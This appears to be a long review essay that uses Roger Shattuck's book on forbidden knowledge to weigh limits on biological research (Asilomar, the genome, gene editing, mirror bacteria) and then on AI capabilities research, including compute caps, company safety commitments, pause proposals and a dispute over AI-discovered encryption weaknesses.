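Federal officials began to relax the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Watson soon regretted signing the letter and called the affair an overreaction to imaginary dangers. Berg still thought the pause had earned public trust and allowed the research to continue safely. Shattuck sides with Berg and praises the episode for "a public airing of questions" that only scientists had discussed before. Kempner and colleagues describe the same effect less flatteringly. They say a moratorium reassures the public that scientists deserve their money and autonomy, which keeps outside regulators away.

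The absence of accidents doesn't settle who was right, because either harmless bacteria or good precautions could explain it. But the safety record stayed good after the rules were relaxed and the work had spread to thousands of laboratories, so the original risk was probably small. Nobody knew that in 1974, and finding out was worth a delay of months. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The discussions at Asilomar did not address the ethicist Daniel Callahan's broader question, quoted in an essay on genetic engineering in The New York Review of Books, of how people can "possess power without being possessed by it".

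Shattuck seems to get one later episode wrong. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that an inventor could patent a living bacterium. The inventor, Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, had made a microbe that breaks down oil, without using recombinant DNA. Shattuck appears to link the ruling to Cohen, who shared a separate patent with Boyer on the recombinant method, which the Patent Office granted that December. The correct story suits Shattuck's argument better, because Cohen and Boyer came to the method through basic research on bacteria, and Stanford went on to license it to hundreds of companies.

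### The human genome

When Shattuck was writing, biologists were partway through the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort begun in 1990 to read the whole sequence of human DNA. He treats it as a mixed case. He complains that biologists had oversold the project, seemed more interested in genomes than in people, and worried only about the threat of lawsuits. He also fears that their work will bring back eugenics and lead to "editing our genetic text".

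Shattuck was right that the genome project was oversold. He wrote that science "is neither a sin nor a grail", and the project's promoters had themselves used the word "grail". Another critic in The New York Review of Books had mocked the belief that a full description of our genes would tell us "what it is to be human". The language was no more modest in June 2000, when President Clinton said at the White House ceremony for the draft sequence, "we are learning the language in which God created life", as Katherine Xue recalls in her review of *Evolving Ourselves*. The project declared the sequence complete in 2003, though other researchers did not fill the last gaps until 2022. It contained about 20,000 protein-coding genes, far fewer than many biologists had expected, and most common diseases turned out to depend on small effects from many of them. Doctors now use the sequence to diagnose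 rare disorders and choose cancer drugs, which is valuable but much less than the promoters' language implied.

The charge that the Human Genome Project neglected people was only partly fair, because it spent between 3 and 5 per cent of its budget on studying ethical, legal and social questions. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops health insurers and most employers from using people's genetic information against them. It doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

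Not all the scientists were as untroubled as Shattuck thought. The Nation's *Germline Warfare* reports that, just before the draft genome was announced, Eric Lander, whose team had decoded the largest portion of it, publicly called for strict limits on what scientists could do with the genome. A molecular biologist writing in Columbia University's 21stC took a view close to Shattuck's, urging colleagues to take responsibility for the larger results of their research "along with credit for the results themselves".

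His fear of editing came true in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A court later sent him to prison for three years. Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong conference where He Jiankui defended his work, called it a failure of self-regulation by scientists. This was a considerable concession forty years after Baltimore's essay, but it concerned an application and left his defence of basic research intact. He Jiankui used CRISPR, which came from basic research on how bacteria fight viruses. If someone had stopped that research for fear of edited babies, patients would also have lost the sickle-cell treatment that regulators approved in 2023. It was better to limit the editing of embryos, and in 2019 Lander, Berg and others called for a moratorium on it.

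The eugenics Shattuck feared has not returned as state policy. Parents now make most of the choices, through prenatal tests and embryo screening, and companies have begun to sell rankings of embryos by predicted traits. His comparison with Nazi Germany does not account for the difference between state compulsion and parental choice, although many separate choices could still add up to something he would have deplored.

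### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, a more recent case, fit the image of Odysseus better than anything in the book. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one. In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* about the risks of doing so. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other organisms that keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists recommended that no one create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for work towards creating them.

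Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life, and they thought it was at least a decade away. They made the commitment early, when they still had fairly little to lose by giving it up, much as Odysseus gave his order before he could hear the song. They also wanted to protect research on individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs, so they had to draw a line inside basic research. Shattuck doubted that anyone could find the frontier between pure and applied research, but these biologists drew their line without it, by asking which object would be dangerous once it existed and working back to the steps that lead only to it.

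### Shattuck's conclusion and the objections to it

Shattuck proposes much milder limits on science than his images suggest. He would mainly restrict applications, and perhaps a few areas of pure research. He would also have scientists take an oath, because he thinks a life in science has become "as much a stewardship" as holy orders or medicine. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books judges that Shattuck is no more committed to prohibiting research than to censoring Sade.

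The oath is his most concrete proposal, and others have since made similar ones. Bettridge, Cook and colleagues (2018), at Johns Hopkins, proposed a Scientist's Oath partly because Americans moderately distrust scientists' motives, and they wanted to send the public a clear message about scientists' ideals. Such a message might do some good, but it does not bind scientists. Unlike doctors, most of them have no licence that they could lose for breaking the rules of their profession.

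Edward Teller, who championed the American hydrogen bomb, rejected limits on knowledge. He said there is no case "where ignorance should be preferred to knowledge—especially if the knowledge is terrible", because nobody can predict what knowledge will lead to. Shattuck answers with the example of Odysseus, which doesn't quite refute Teller, because Odysseus hears the whole song and gives up only the freedom to act on it. The warning about mirror bacteria also partly supports Teller, since biologists needed considerable knowledge to see the danger. But he is wrong to conclude that we should always prefer more knowledge because we cannot predict its effects. Uncertainty favours going ahead when people can correct a mistake afterwards, which may be impossible once a self-replicating organism has been released.

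The physician and essayist Lewis Thomas made a gentler case in "The Hazards of Science" (1977), written during the recombinant DNA dispute. He accepted that laboratories need safety rules but rejected the idea that wanting to understand nature could itself be hubris. He thought people are so full of questions that suppressing their curiosity would be more unnatural than following it. Shattuck could reply that even if curiosity is natural, people still have to decide how to act on it. The two hardly disagree in practice, since Thomas allowed for the kind of precaution that Shattuck praises.

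Kirkus Reviews and First Things complained that the book is weaker on science and short of practical advice, and both complaints are fair. Shattuck writes more about Oppenheimer's conscience than about who should have overruled him, and he gives five grounds for a limit without saying how strong they must be to justify one.

He also pays little attention to the limits that scientists already observe without any law or oath. More than a third of Kempner's 41 researchers said they or their colleagues had decided not to pursue or publish work because it went against accepted views in their field. The constraint they mentioned most often was the expectation of trouble. One group had good evidence that vouchers could help cocaine users stay clean, but dropped the subject after imagining the headline in the local paper. A student gave up a thesis on sexual harassment because companies didn't want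 the data to exist. Outside pressure sometimes improved research, and one neuroscientist credited animal rights activists with making scientists more careful about their animals.

Scientists in the 1990s were therefore more constrained than Shattuck supposed, but the constraints were often embarrassment or money and had little to do with danger. Such limits can also disappear without anyone deciding to lift them. One of the microbiologists said that nobody in their right mind would apply for a grant to study the genetics of race, but researchers were actively studying it by the time the interviews were published.

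## What the framework implies for AI capabilities research

Shattuck's book has had little visible influence on writing about artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) cites it once, in a footnote, as a guide to forbidden knowledge in literature and myth. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. He calls it a data hazard if the risk comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, and an idea hazard if the general idea is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many published ideas is the potent one. An editor could apply these labels more easily than Shattuck's six kinds of forbidden knowledge, though Bostrom catalogues the harms without weighing them against the benefits of information.

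In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) applied the phrase to the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He credits it to Kempner and colleagues and to Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists*, and does not cite Shattuck. He proposed grading a finding by how much harm it could do and how soon, how easily people could obtain it, how much skill they would need to misuse it, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. His main example was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four stages between February and November 2019 because it feared automated disinformation. OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse", and far stronger models now run on ordinary laptops.

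Hagendorff is not quite consistent about what he wants to limit. He concludes that limits should apply to sharing results rather than pursuing them, but earlier he says that in some areas researchers have a duty not to do the work at all. He would also restrict only narrow strands of applied research and leave foundational research alone. This assumes a frontier between foundational and applied research, which Shattuck called a phantom.

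Neither Bostrom nor Hagendorff applies Shattuck's argument to AI. Its implications for AI capabilities research, meaning work intended to make AI systems able to do more, are therefore inferences from the book, not positions that any of the three men took.

### A result that is also a tool

Researchers train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at the tasks they set. The finished weights are both an experimental result, showing how much ability a given amount of data and computing will produce, and the working system. After Hahn and Strassmann split the uranium atom, building the bomb took years of work and a huge industrial effort, but someone who obtains a model's weights and has suitable computers can use them the same day.

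Hagendorff ranks what researchers share on a scale from an idea, through code and trained models, to a ready-made product. The physicists of 1939 were near the bottom of that scale. A company that has just trained a model is close to the top before it has published anything, so Shattuck's doubt about the distinction between pure and applied research applies more strongly to AI than to the sciences he discussed.

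A company can still keep the weights to itself and let customers use the model over the internet, as Hagendorff recommended. The line between holding a model and releasing it is much easier to find than the line between pure and applied science. But withholding the weights does not limit what a model produces inside the company. In a joint statement with OpenAI published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". Companies run such tests partly to learn, before releasing a model, what it can do, and these tests produced the sort of finding that makes people worry about the models.

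Developers can also try to decide in advance what a model will be bad at. A company that left material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data would be choosing a shorter reach for the model than it could have had, which is roughly what Shattuck meant by respecting one's *portée*. But the model would probably still pick up some of the skill from general ability in programming and reasoning, which no company would want to remove. If the company also published the weights, anyone with enough money and expertise could try to train the model on the missing material.

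### Who can loosen the knots

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. In a typical policy, a company names a capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further.

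These promises are better than the scientist's oath that Shattuck wanted, because they state a condition that somebody can check. The companies also made them before they were tempted, as Odysseus did when he gave his crew their order. However, the companies mostly write the policies, run the tests and interpret the results themselves, and they can revise the policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while competitors went ahead.

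Kaplan may have been right. But Odysseus knew that he would want to be released, and he asked for ropes that would hold anyway. Competition was the most foreseeable temptation, and a commitment that lapses when rivals press on does not hold when it would be hardest to keep.

People outside the companies have begun to control some of the limits on AI development. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would formalise this practice by requiring companies to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. It also reports that a White House task force has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external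 safety auditors.

Government control keeps companies from abandoning the limits they set for themselves, but when that control is secret, nobody outside a small circle can tell why officials held back a particular AI model or whether they were right. The people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, could at least follow the argument over recombinant DNA in public hearings. Shattuck praised the openness of that debate and would have had little reason to praise secret control of AI.

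### Crash programmes and slower ones

Shattuck also warned against crash programmes, which put money and talent into one goal as fast as possible. The competition to build more capable AI has much the same momentum as the Manhattan Project, but it involves several companies and at least two countries, and each can cite the others as a reason not to slow down.

Bostrom offers an argument for slowing down that Shattuck could have used. A country far ahead in military technology may gain little by inventing faster, because its secrets leak. Both sides then get more destructive weapons sooner, while the gap between them stays about the same. Bostrom suggests that the leader might do best to advance at the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable lead. That is sensible advice for a leader with a comfortable margin and a way to measure it, but American AI companies may have neither.

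Many proposals to slow AI would limit "compute", the amount of calculation used to train a model. A compute cap limits either the size of a training run or the number of chips that anyone may use without supervision. Very few factories make advanced chips, and large clusters of them use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find and count them. The cap is attractive from Shattuck's side of the argument because it restricts what people build without restricting what they know or publish.

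A fixed cap on computing also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the field, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a government set a cap, developers could stay under it and build a model that would have needed eight times as much computing when the cap was set. The government would have to keep lowering the cap or slow research on algorithms too.

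In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international ban under which nobody could keep more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. This goes well beyond Shattuck, who would mainly restrict applications. Their proposal depends on the claim in the book's title, that an artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. If that is even fairly likely, the ban is proportionate, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. People who think it very unlikely have good reason to support only the cap on chips, since a ban on publishing ideas is a heavier burden and harder to police.

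The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is milder and closer to Shattuck's complaint about haste. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for two of Epoch's halvings.

Some AI researchers also want a slower pace. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a halt, but they did ask for a way to restrain their own field, and few of the physicists at Los Alamos did anything comparable before the bomb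 was finished.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Encryption turns a message into a form that only the holder of a key can read. An attacker could in principle work out the key to much of the encryption used on the internet, but the calculation would take far too long. The security of bank transfers and private messages therefore depends on an estimate of what anyone can calculate in practice, and AI has made that estimate less reliable.

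Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

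Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had asked for the work to stop. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. A Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites anonymous sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complied. The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and let the agency see significant findings first.

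Four of Shattuck's six kinds of forbidden knowledge have some bearing on the case, and the other two, fragile and double-bound knowledge, have almost none. The weaknesses were inaccessible until AI became good enough at mathematics to find them. They became prohibited, loosely speaking, when the NSA made its request, and the clearances would make the prohibition formal. They are clearly dangerous, and they were unwelcome to owners of bitcoin, whose price fell sharply after the government's warning. But they fit best under ambiguous knowledge, because the same weakness can help an attacker read other people's messages and help a defender decide what to replace first.

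Shattuck's five grounds for a limit separate the arguments better. The prudential case is strong, since organisations need time to move to the new standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. The pause looks worse on practical grounds, because it idles some of the people best placed to find out what else is broken. The legal basis is unclear. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them, and the government failed when it tried to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s. Solving a mathematical problem is not morally wrong, but the companies owe some care to people whose records depend on the old systems and who cannot upgrade them themselves. Any sensible limit would have to be what Shattuck calls mixed.

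The best-known critic of slowing the research is the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time, but distinguishes it from slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it and failed, so a ban on trying would leave them without a good reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within national borders or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in more cryptography, but her argument is sound regardless of who makes it.

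Anthropic's conduct shows that her distinction is workable. On 30 November it published separate findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum standards. Goldwasser explains that the new attack would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten systems now in use. So within a week the company published findings that posed a remote danger and withheld others that posed a nearer one, much as Hagendorff's criteria would recommend. In their joint statement, the two companies cite Goldwasser's warning against slowing research but do not mention that they had paused any.

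The NSA is poorly suited to the role of Odysseus's crew. Odysseus could rely on his men because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the song, whereas the agency wants the knowledge first and has its own uses for it. A delay in publication is easier to justify than an open-ended pause in research, because it can end when the vulnerable systems have been replaced. Even then, a spy who has stored old messages could still decrypt them.

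### Building, rivals and the prize

The harm from AI may come from building and running a dangerous model rather than from knowing how to train one. Bostrom lists an "artificial intelligence hazard" separately from data and idea hazards. This distinction is a serious objection to treating AI as forbidden knowledge in Shattuck's sense, and it favours compute caps over bans on research. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that knowing how to build a dangerous system differs from being able to build one only while such systems are expensive. If better algorithms eventually let someone build one with a few chips, controlling the chips will no longer be enough, and it will be too late to withdraw the algorithms.

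Safety researchers also need much of the same knowledge. They have to work with capable models to learn how those models fail, and some of their methods make the models more useful. Training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, helped turn text predictors into popular chatbots. Supporters of a pause answer that it would give safety work time to catch up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months and use the time to work on shared safety protocols. Researchers could learn a great deal from existing models during a pause, but not how a much more capable model behaves, so a pause would help most with problems that have already appeared.

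The objection that rivals will not stop is strongest in mathematics. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, and he expects foreign companies to do whatever American companies are not allowed to do. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which supports his view, since a third laboratory could presumably find them too. A source quoted by Geo News said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The comparison is a little misleading, because the company paused one line of research, not its general work on AI.

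Hagendorff thinks people use "someone else will do it" to dismiss every ethical concern. He replies that restraint spreads by example and that technological leaps are not inevitable, so it is only accurate to say that others *might* do it. Lifland and colleagues argue more practically, for AI as a whole, that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down somewhat too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That is plausible as long as the followers depend on the leader. A slowdown would allow time for an agreement but could not replace one, because a follower that caught up would have no further reason to go slowly.

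Finally, a ban may make the forbidden knowledge more desirable, which is the Wife of Bath effect. Bostrom describes a version of it in which adversaries may infer that an idea is valuable because someone tried to hide it. In the announcement of 5 December, the companies told every intelligence service in the world that some widely used ciphers have mathematical flaws and that AI can find them. This created an idea hazard, although the companies kept the data hazard under control. They were probably right to make the announcement, because defenders would not hurry to replace systems they believed to be sound.

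Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government would gain by winning the race to superintelligence, because everyone would die, so a ban takes away nothing worth having. But a ban would deter only governments that believed this. A government that did not would see a chance to get ahead while its competitors held back.
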